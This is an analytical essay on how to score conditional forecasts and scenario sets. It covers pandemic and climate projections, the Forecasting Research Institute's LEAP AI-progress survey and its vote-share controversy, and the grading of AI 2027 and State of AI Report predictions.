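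A simple ratio would be much less reliable for an epidemic, because infections multiply. An outbreak that grows by 30% a week is 23 times its original size after 12 weeks, and one that grows by 40% is 57 times. A small error in the premise can therefore outweigh everything the model got right. In the hub's round 13, some models gave very different results depending on how immunity faded, even when its average duration and minimum level were the same.

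There is no established formula for correcting AI forecasts when an assumption fails. Suppose A assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow fourfold each year, but it only doubled each year. To correct the forecast, an evaluator would have to know how far AI progress depends on computing power, which forecasters disagree about. Using A's own model for the correction would assume part of what the evaluator is trying to test. Economists' growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress present the same difficulty.

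An evaluator can still ask in advance how task length depends on growth in computing power. Forecaster A could state how long a task AI will be able to complete if computing power doubles, triples or quadruples each year. The evaluator would then score the forecast for the growth rate closest to the actual one, or interpolate between two forecasts, without inventing a correction afterwards.

### High-emission scenarios read as forecasts

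Hansen's 1988 paper assigned no probabilities to its three scenarios, but it described how likely they were. It said that emissions in Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality", called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three" and described the emission cuts in C as more drastic than people generally imagined. The projections became famous when Hansen presented them to the US Congress. Thirty years later, critics compared A and B with the temperature record and concluded that Hansen had predicted too much warming.

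Hausfather and colleagues reply that the difference came largely from emissions, which climate modelers can't be expected to predict. They treat the scenarios as forecasts conditional on emissions, while the critics treat them as unconditional. To judge whether Hansen's model handled the climate well, one should correct for forcing. But someone who planned for the temperatures in Scenario B because Hansen had called it the most plausible can fairly complain that it overstated the warming by half.

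Climate researchers have had a similar dispute about RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the extreme high end of the plausible range, but many studies labeled it "business as usual", which readers could easily take to mean the expected future. Critics objected that it required an implausible expansion of coal use. Defenders answered that total emissions had so far stayed close to it, and that planners need to examine bad cases even if they are unlikely. A stated probability would have let researchers debate how likely the scenario was separately from whether it was worth studying, because a scenario with a 5% chance can be well worth studying without being the expected future.

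Counting published scenarios can't supply the missing probabilities. If 30% of the scenarios in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) database reach a certain temperature, that doesn't mean the world has a 30% chance of reaching it. Some models and studies appear in the database far more often than others. Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by comparing it with the population, but *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* points out that nobody knows what the population of scenarios is. It could be every published scenario or every plausible one, including those nobody has modeled.

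A forecaster can reasonably decline to give probabilities when the scenarios depend on the reader's own choice. A government deciding between two vaccination policies, for example, doesn't need a forecast of its own decision. But most readers can't control global emissions or the evolution of a virus, so they need to know how likely each scenario is.

### Giving credit for good premises

Both repairs give forecasters little reason to choose their assumptions well. If evaluators score only the weeks when events nearly matched the assumptions, a team whose assumptions hold for 10 weeks can get the same average score as a team whose assumptions hold for 40. The second team was much more useful, but the average leaves out the weeks when the first team's projections were obsolete. If evaluators correct for wrong assumptions, they deliberately remove the resulting error from the score.

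Howerton and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting how long the scenario assumptions held and how often they bracketed the truth. But designers can always bracket the truth by assuming vaccination levels of 0% and 100%. It would be fairer to have designers give an 80% band for vaccination coverage and to score it with an interval score.

Vague assumptions can also go untested. From round 13 on, the hub included hypothetical new variants in its scenarios, a sensible response to earlier surprises. But Howerton and colleagues had no data on how well the real variants evaded immunity, so they treated every assumed level of immune escape as realistic and considered the scenarios valid for the whole period. The later rounds may have stayed valid longer because the designers had become better at anticipating variants, because their assumptions had become harder to contradict, or because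 no new variant changed the pandemic as much as Omicron had.

The most direct solution is to give the premise its own probability and score that as well. The log scores for the premise and for the outcome given the premise add together, as the two parts of the basketball forecast's score did.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI has a 70% chance of handling week-long software tasks in 2030 if the market for advanced chips stays open. One gives the market a 90% chance of staying open, and the other gives it a 50% chance.

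| What happens | Premise at 0.9 | Premise at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The market stays open and AI manages the tasks | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| Governments restrict chip sales | 2.30 | 0.69 |

If an evaluator scored only the conditional forecast, both would get 0.36 in the first case and no score in the second. Scoring the premise as well distinguishes them in each case.

The hub could have done the same for new variants. Teams could have estimated the chance that an unanticipated variant would take over before the end of each round, even though nobody could have described Omicron a year in advance. This happened in 7 of the 14 published rounds. A team that said 50% every time would have had an average log score of 0.69, while a team that said 5% every time would have had 1.52.

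## Vague scenarios settled by a panel of judges

Epidemic and climate projections rest on measurable premises, such as vaccination rates and emissions. But when a scenario is a page of prose about AI in 2030, two people can agree on every fact about that year and still disagree about whether a description labeled "rapid" fits it. Someone then has to decide, and how they decide changes what forecasters should report.

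### Why descriptions are hard to judge

A long description contains many claims. If a scenario contains ten independent claims and each is 90% likely, all ten will come true only about 35% of the time. A rule that requires every claim to hold would reject most scenarios, including good ones. Whoever writes a more lenient rule has to decide how many claims can fail, and whether a mistake about novels matters as much as a mistake about science.

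Words of degree cause a different problem. The slow, moderate and rapid futures that A and B forecast come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose slow scenario mentions "mediocre creative content". Readers disagree about where mediocre ends and good begins, and their standards may shift as they get used to better AI. Murphy and colleagues limit this shift by tying many of the descriptions to 2025, for example to what publishers would have accepted that year.

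The features of a scenario can also change independently. Software can improve quickly while robots do not improve at all, and the description includes no rule for combining the two.

Descriptions like these fail the clairvoyance test, because even someone who had watched every day of 2030 couldn't tell you whether AI runs a film studio "at the level of highly competent CEOs" until you explained how competent that is and who decides. A question that passes the test is whether a certain robot emptied the dishwasher without help in 50 homes chosen at random.

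### How the method changes the best answer

Suppose the question is whether "rapid" describes AI in 2030. A forecaster thinks three situations are possible and estimates how a panel of judges would vote in each.

| Situation in 2030 | Forecaster's probability | Judges who would say "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly rapid | 0.20 | 90% |
| Unclear | 0.30 | 45% |
| Clearly not rapid | 0.50 | 5% |

If the evaluator uses squared error, the forecaster's best answer depends on how the evaluator settles the question.

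| Method | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Void the question if the outcome is unclear | 29% |
| Give half credit if the outcome is unclear | 35% |
| Go by the majority of the judges | 20% |
| Go by the share of the judges | 34% |

If unclear cases are voided, the forecast is scored only in the clear ones, so the best report is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. Readers may mistake this for the overall chance of rapid progress, but it is the chance given a clear outcome. The evaluator also decides afterwards what counts as unclear, and may be tempted to void the questions that a favorite forecaster got wrong.

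Partial credit uses every question. The evaluator gives the outcome a grade g between 0 and 1 and scores the forecast p as (p − g)². The expected score is

(p − expected grade)² + variance of the grade

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is the expected grade, here 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.35. But different beliefs can produce the same report. One person may be sure that the grade for rapid progress in 2030 will be 0.5, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both should report 0.5, and they will get the same score whatever happens. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to ask them how likely each grade is.

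A majority vote turns the question into an event that either happens or doesn't, and takes the decision away from the evaluator. But a small change in the judges' views can greatly change the best answer. If 55% of the judges instead of 45% would say "rapid" in the unclear case, the best answer jumps from 20% to 50%. If the share of votes is used instead, it rises only from 34% to 37%. The share is a form of partial credit in which the judges supply the grade, so it has the same weakness as other partial credit.

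Both kinds of vote measure what judges say about the world, and judges can all make the same mistake. They may also have a stake in the result. LEAP's panelists forecast a vote in which many of them will take part, and they could vote for the scenario they predicted. With 339 experts, one vote moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points, but a large group with the same stake could shift it noticeably.

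### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, doesn't need an outcome. Forecasters predict what another group of forecasters will say, and the evaluator measures how far each prediction is from that group's median. This gives a score within days, even on a question that nobody can settle for decades. It encourages careful thinking if forecasters expect the other group to think carefully too. However, it discourages them from using knowledge that few others have. Someone who has good reason to believe 40% but expects the other group's median to be 20% should report 20% to score well.

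*Peer prediction* rewards a judge's answer for how well it predicts another judge's answer. Suppose each judge has a 40% chance of privately thinking that AI progress has been rapid. A judge who thinks so puts the chance that another judge agrees at 70%, while a judge who doesn't think so puts the chance that another judge does at 20%. The evaluator turns a vote for "rapid" into a 70% forecast that another judge will vote "rapid", and a vote for "not rapid" into a 20% forecast, then scores that forecast against the vote of another judge chosen at random.

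| Judge's private opinion | Expected score if honest | Expected score if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Not rapid | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Lower scores are better, so a judge does best by answering honestly as long as the other judges are honest. But if all the judges agree to say "not rapid" whatever they think, each of them scores 0.04, which is better than any honest judge can expect. The evaluator also needs to know the values 0.7 and 0.2 in advance.

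Murphy and colleagues name reciprocal scoring as one possible method for LEAP. Another is choice matching, which ties a person's reward partly to how well people who gave the same answer predict everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which combined expert forecasts of a similar kind proved accurate in hindsight. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of these methods can detect an error that the whole group shares.

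### Three futures and no fourth option

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. The table lists some of the descriptions' main claims in shortened form.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
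| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated labs make fast but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Good enough for mainstream publishers after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
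| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |

The descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is typically at least as reliable as professionals who do the work and costs no more than paying a suitable professional for the same working time.

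The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. FRI plans to ask the panel in December 2030. If the panel no longer exists, FRI will recruit another with a similar mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Murphy and colleagues call this vote "ground truth", the same label they use for official statistics.

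The list has no "none of these" option, so the judges must assign any future to one of the three scenarios. This is the nearest-branch rule, with judges deciding which scenario is nearest, and forecaster B would have to give up its 0.20. On average, the experts expected 28% of the judges to choose the slow scenario and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one.

### What the 23% meant

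When FRI published these results in November 2025, it reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Its online announcement left out the words "most closely". Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey had asked for vote shares, not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By early December, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

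The blogger titotal, who helped persuade FRI to make the change, points out that FRI had mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to get the most votes, and what share of the votes it will get. FRI had asked about the share, described the question in a footnote as one about probability, and reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if not. The expected share is

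0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

FRI scores such answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is 36%, well above the expert's actual belief of 23%. If FRI used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. The share will be 20% in 77% of cases, so a higher answer would increase the error more often than reduce it.

We can also work backwards from an answer to a belief:

Belief = (answer − share if not rapid) / (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

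Here is what an answer of 23% would imply for experts with different opinions of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is true | Share choosing "rapid" if it is false | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The published figure is a probability of rapid progress only if these errors happen to cancel out or the panel is certain to be unanimous and right. Bouchard uses a volcano to show why the wording is confusing. If we ask what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted, the share will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard thinks someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should therefore answer 100%. That is the best answer under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. To answer well, people needed to know the scoring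 rule and do this kind of calculation.

Probably few respondents answered the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and titotal notes that it ended without a reminder of what respondents were being asked. One superforecaster who took part later admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many others did the same, so correcting the report's wording didn't fully fix the result.

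FRI's researchers asked about votes because they wanted to measure accuracy, and nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" without some way to settle it. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gives the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If the researchers ask Bob to predict his colleagues' votes, they can reward him for accuracy. titotal replies that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may see an even chance of rapid progress and trust the panel completely, or may think the panelists vote at random.

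Under titotal's proposed replacement, experts would give their own probability for each scenario, the chance that each will get the most votes, and the share of panelists who will agree with them if progress really is rapid. FRI could score only the last two answers, but readers would learn from the first what the experts believed. This seems clearly better, although it would lengthen a survey that already took the median expert 44 minutes. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions, and titotal accepts that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

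### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard's original objection was that the slow scenario already describes a lot of progress. Bouchard thought that robots that load dishwashers and AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs were close to human-level general AI. Readers who see this as the slowest of three scenarios may take it as the least progress they should expect. Bouchard would have made the slowest scenario one in which progress nearly stops.

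Some evidence supports this. When Bouchard checked in December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, later than the slow scenario's deadline, though that question adds its own conditions. But Connacher Murphy, who led the LEAP paper, told Bouchard that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree this much about the present will also disagree about which scenario is closest in 2030.

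Murphy defended the question by arguing that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that the words "best matching" already cover futures slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. Murphy also argued that asking people to predict the panel's vote, though unintuitive, lets FRI pay them for accuracy. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, agreed that an option for progress "falling behind all of the three scenarios" might have improved the question.

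Under the "best matching" wording, the panel should vote for "slow" if AI stagnates. But "slow" then covers both a standstill and a world with useful household robots, and a reader can't tell how the 28% is divided between them. The wording also doesn't prevent the list of scenarios from influencing people's answers. Tereick doubted that the list had much influence, because people who found the slow scenario too ambitious should have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another.

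Bouchard is right about that, and the fault-tree experiments give a reason to expect some effect, though they don't show how large it would be here. Bouchard cites an earlier FRI survey on human extinction by 2100 to show that wording can change answers enormously. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events. FRI could test the LEAP question by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

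### Other questions put to the same panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked LEAP panelists about broad progress in ways that avoid the confusion over shares. In the April and May 2026 survey, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

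A majority either agrees or doesn't, so the experts' median answer of 80% is a probability, though only of how the panel votes. One hard-to-automate occupation would technically rule out AGI under this definition, and panelists may or may not overlook it. The experts also gave a median year of 2050, assuming that a majority eventually agrees. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives only about a 40% chance of such a vote by 2050. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

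Another question asks how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. LEAP offered levels 5 to 10 as answers. Level 5 is comparable to a leading brand of windshield wipers, level 8 to electricity, and level 10 to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues chose not to resolve this question, which they called "inherently subjective", and rewarded thoughtful explanations instead of accuracy.

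Unscored answers can still show whether people are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These numbers don't show which group was closer to the truth.

Questions with measurable answers can reveal errors quickly. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in a test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set, though a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The experts still learned within weeks that their forecast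 was probably too low, whereas the vote on the three scenarios will come more than five years after the first forecasts.

LEAP's most precise question about scientific progress concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Six were still open in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

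In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six. If the question resolves as "yes", the median forecast will have a single-term Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter of forecasts will score below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter above 0.49. So we already have some evidence about which experts judged this subject better.

Even this question leaves some room for argument. For it to resolve as "yes", the institute must report that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. "Important" is also a matter of degree, but the mathematicians only have to judge one proof in their own field, which is much easier than judging the state of AI as a whole. The bigger risk is delay, because the question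 has separate deadlines in 2027, 2030 and 2040, and resolves as "no" for any deadline that passes without a report.

### A future with parts of all three

The Riemann proof also shows why the 2030 vote could be difficult. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late 2026 it had gone far beyond that in mathematics. In software, AI often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which suggests progress between the slow and moderate scenarios. These achievements don't show whether a robot can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

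Suppose this unevenness continues, and the panel faces the following world in December 2030.

| Feature | Closest scenario |
|---|---|
| Research | Rapid |
| Software | Rapid |
| Novels | Moderate |
| Household robots | Slow |
| Self-driving cars | Slow |

Panelists who agree on all the facts can still choose different scenarios, only because they weigh the features differently. One who averages the five features will choose "moderate", although only the novels fit it. One who cares mostly about science and software will choose "rapid", and one who thinks robots are the decisive test will choose "slow".

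If 30% of the panel chooses slow, 45% moderate and 25% rapid, the votes exactly match forecaster A's probabilities. If the evaluator treats the vote shares as the outcome, A's sum of squared gaps is 0, a perfect score, while B, who gave 0.20 to "none of these", scores 0.055. A gets the better score even though none of A's scenarios described this world and B allowed for that possibility. The perfect score only shows that A's probabilities matched the panel's split. If the evaluator instead treats the most popular scenario as the outcome, A scores 0.455, the same as if progress had clearly been moderate.

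FRI could avoid much of this by changing the ballot. Panelists could vote on each feature separately, which would show whether they disagree about the facts or about how much each feature matters. They could also say whether any of the scenarios fits well. FRI would still need to score the original forecasts by the original rule, but readers would know whether a "moderate" result meant moderate progress or an average of extremes.

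### Economic forecasts that depend on the vote

The three scenarios also serve as premises for other forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people what would happen to the US economy under each scenario. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample included 69 economists.

This survey's question was clearer than LEAP's. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and were told to allow for disagreement among the experts. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, compared with 23% in LEAP, and the wording may be part of the reason. Someone who is sure that the votes will split 25%, 50% and 25% should answer 25% if asked what share of the votes "rapid" will get, but 0% if asked how likely it is to win. The two surveys also had different respondents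 and were run at different times.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045 to 2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Karger and colleagues then asked why economists' forecasts differ. They combined all the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into one distribution and divided its variance into parts. About 84% came from the uncertainty of individual economists, 16% from disagreement about the effects of a given level of progress on the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about the level of progress.

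Arithmetic makes this plausible. The economists' median forecasts put growth about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. If two economists differ by 20 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, that alone makes their overall growth forecasts differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, the middle half of the economists' forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

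Vague scenarios could also produce this pattern. The rapid scenario combines AI that outperforms people at mental work with robots that outperform them at physical work. An economist who pictures both will expect larger effects than one who pictures only the first, and the analysis will count the gap as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference. In the written explanations, most people who departed from the description assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. That similarity makes the forecasts easier to compare, but it also means that some forecasts labeled "rapid" describe a world that the panel in 2030 might call moderate.

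A conditional forecast is scored only if its premise holds. If the panel chooses "moderate", an evaluator would compare actual growth with the economists' 2.6% forecast for that scenario and void their 3.3% forecast for the rapid one. In a close vote, a handful of panelists could decide which forecast counts. Panelists who have just lived through an economic boom may also be quicker to call AI progress rapid, even though the scenarios describe only what AI can do. Whether the premise holds would then depend partly on growth, the outcome being forecast. A measured premise, such as the length of software task that AI can complete, would avoid both problems, but it would not cover what the scenarios say about robots.

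## Published AI scenarios graded after the fact

LEAP's panelists won't vote on their three scenarios until December 2030. Some other scenarios include dates and numbers, so anyone can start checking them within months. The best-known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that take over more and more of its research. During 2027, the systems progress from doing all of the company's coding to superintelligence, meaning they far surpass the best humans. The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

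This scenario set has two branches, no stated probabilities and no "none of these" option. The branches are identical until they split, and so far people have graded only the shared part.

*AI 2027* describes somewhat faster progress than its authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level general AI, but their medians were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, give every other year less, and still think such AI will probably arrive after 2030. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the authors saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower than the story. Reality falling behind the story therefore doesn't count against their beliefs unless we know how far behind they expected it to be.

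### From fifteen measurements to one number

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method with four steps: write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and, if they are, estimate how fast and adjust the rest of the forecast to match. Each of 15 measured quantities gets a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the story.

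| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The authors then averaged the multipliers in two ways. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether they used means or medians. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the first method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, so they didn't want those seven predictions to dominate.

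An invented example with the same number of predictions shows how much this choice matters.

| Category | Predictions | Pace of each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 7 | 0.9 |
| Test scores | 4 | 0.6 |
| Revenue and company value | 2 | 0.8 |
| Speedup of AI research | 2 | 0.2 |

The mean of the 15 predictions is 0.71 and their median is 0.80. The mean of the four categories is 0.63 and their median is 0.70. A critic could therefore quote 0.63 and a supporter 0.80, both calculated correctly. The AI Futures Project chose the less flattering method, so self-interest probably did not drive the choice, but it would have been better to fix the weights before the results came in.

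The choice also moves the dates that the authors infer. In the scenario, the climb from full coding automation to superintelligence, which they call *takeoff*, lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after they published the story. To convert a date, we divide by the pace:

Months after April 2025 = months in the scenario / pace

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
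| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The 65% row matches the authors' own conclusion of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### The same path, only slower

A single pace makes sense only if reality is following the story's path at a different speed. The method's third step is supposed to check this, but the authors do this by judgment, and the average can't replace that check. An average of 0.65 could mean that every quantity is moving at 0.65 of the predicted speed, in which case the story is late, or that half are moving at 1.0 and the other half at 0.3, a mixture that the story never described.

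The February results look partly like a mixture. Revenue was ahead of schedule, company value was well behind, and AI was speeding up research much less than in the scenario. A reader who sees only "65%" can't tell that some quantities were ahead of schedule and others behind.

The pace of a quantity can also depend on how the evaluator measures it. Suppose a scenario has revenue rising from $5 billion to $20 billion, but it only reaches $10 billion. Actual revenue has made a third of the predicted rise if measured in dollars, and half if measured in doublings. A related problem arose with METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% success. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, because the graph contained an error. Anyone who had relied on the graph could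 fairly use the second figure.

The method works worst for the research speedup. After publication, the authors decided they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 at the start of the year and 1.5 at the end, while the true factors are 1.1 and 1.3. Both rise by 0.2, but the true factor ends the year where the scenario's began, so the measured pace is zero. A single pace multiplier can't show that the forecaster was wrong about the starting level but right about the rate of change.

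Outsiders graded one of the same predictions more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September, three points short of the scenario's 85% and about a month late. The AI Futures Project took Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best score by mid-2025, while the outside check gives that model 80%. The higher figures probably come from letting a model make several attempts and pick the best. The month's delay is also larger than it sounds, because the authors made the prediction only about four months before its deadline.

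### Three more gradings in 2026

The authors returned to the comparison several times during the year.

| Month | Reality compared with the scenario | What the authors inferred |
|---|---|---|
| February | 58 to 66% of the pace | Takeoff starts in late 2027, or mid-2028 after adjustments |
| April | About 65% | Full coding automation in 2028 |
| August | About 70 to 90% | Full coding automation in mid-2027 at 75%, or early 2028 at 60% |
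| November | Five months ahead on the speedup due to AI | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

The April figure, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was the same as the February one. The August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and part of the rise since February may come from a change in the list of predictions. That update dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which had included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and those about computing power in late 2025. It also split the research speedup into separate figures for public and internal AI systems. Dropping predictions whose dates had passed was reasonable, but finding out whether reality had sped up would require comparing the same items in February and August.

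The August review also found that some predicted events had not happened at all. In the story, China's government merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. A merger that hasn't happened can't be scored as 75% complete, so such claims need their own probabilities. Among the measured quantities, the authors called public attention to AI their biggest error, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

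In November, the comparison changed direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise read METR's result as several months ahead of the story. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

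This is a serious problem for the stretched calendar. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the authors' own model forecasts. If AI accelerates its own development, which is the story's central claim, the pace can't stay at 65% or 75%, and a slow start can lead to a fast middle. METR's range is wide and describes one company, so "five months ahead" may not last either. But a constant multiplier would have been a bad guide whether the acceleration continues or stalls.

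### Counting hits and misses

Most people who grade predictions use a simpler method and call each one a hit or a miss. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous set. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025.

The success rate depends heavily on how partial hits are scored. It is 48% if they get no credit and 57% if they get half credit, as in the authors' second figure, and it would be 67% with full credit. The ten predictions made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their success rate ranges from 20% with no credit for partial hits to 70% with full credit.

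A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were, which readers can't judge without probabilities. Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions that everyone considers 95% likely, such as "no government will ban AI this year", and nine come true. Another makes ten that most people consider 10% likely, and five come true. The first has a hit rate of 90% and the second 50%, although the second knew far more than other people did. The State of AI Report says that a prediction of nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". It argues that most of its own predictions were unlikely events, which would make its 48% hit rate impressive, but it didn't record a probability for each one.

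Stated probabilities solve only part of this problem, because a forecaster can also get good Brier scores by answering easy questions. The evaluator also needs a rival's forecasts on the same questions. If the second forecaster had said 50% each time and a rival had said 10%, their average single-term Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.41, and the evaluator could see the forecaster's skill. On the easy questions, both would have said 95% and scored the same.

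Many of the report's misses were predictions that came true after their deadlines. In 2018, its authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. They accept the miss, because a forecast with a deadline should count as wrong if the event happens later. Spreading probability over several years would have earned the forecast some credit under the CRPS and shown readers how sure the authors were about the date.

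Other people have graded *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which called human-level general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A mid-2026 scorecard rates three of its predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. That is three out of all eight, or three out of four if we leave out the open and too-early ones. An "on track" rating is itself a forecast, because the prediction could still fail. The eight predictions don't include the essay's forecast of AI revenue, which was behind schedule at the time.

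The one "wrong" verdict depends on how the prediction is read. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade as companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, the best open models were a few months behind the leading ones, so they clearly hadn't faded. But the very best models were still proprietary, and a defender could say that this was the real claim. The scorecard's author chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. The author also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict. Few scorecards include such a rule, and it makes later changes to a verdict much easier to check.

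### When authors grade themselves

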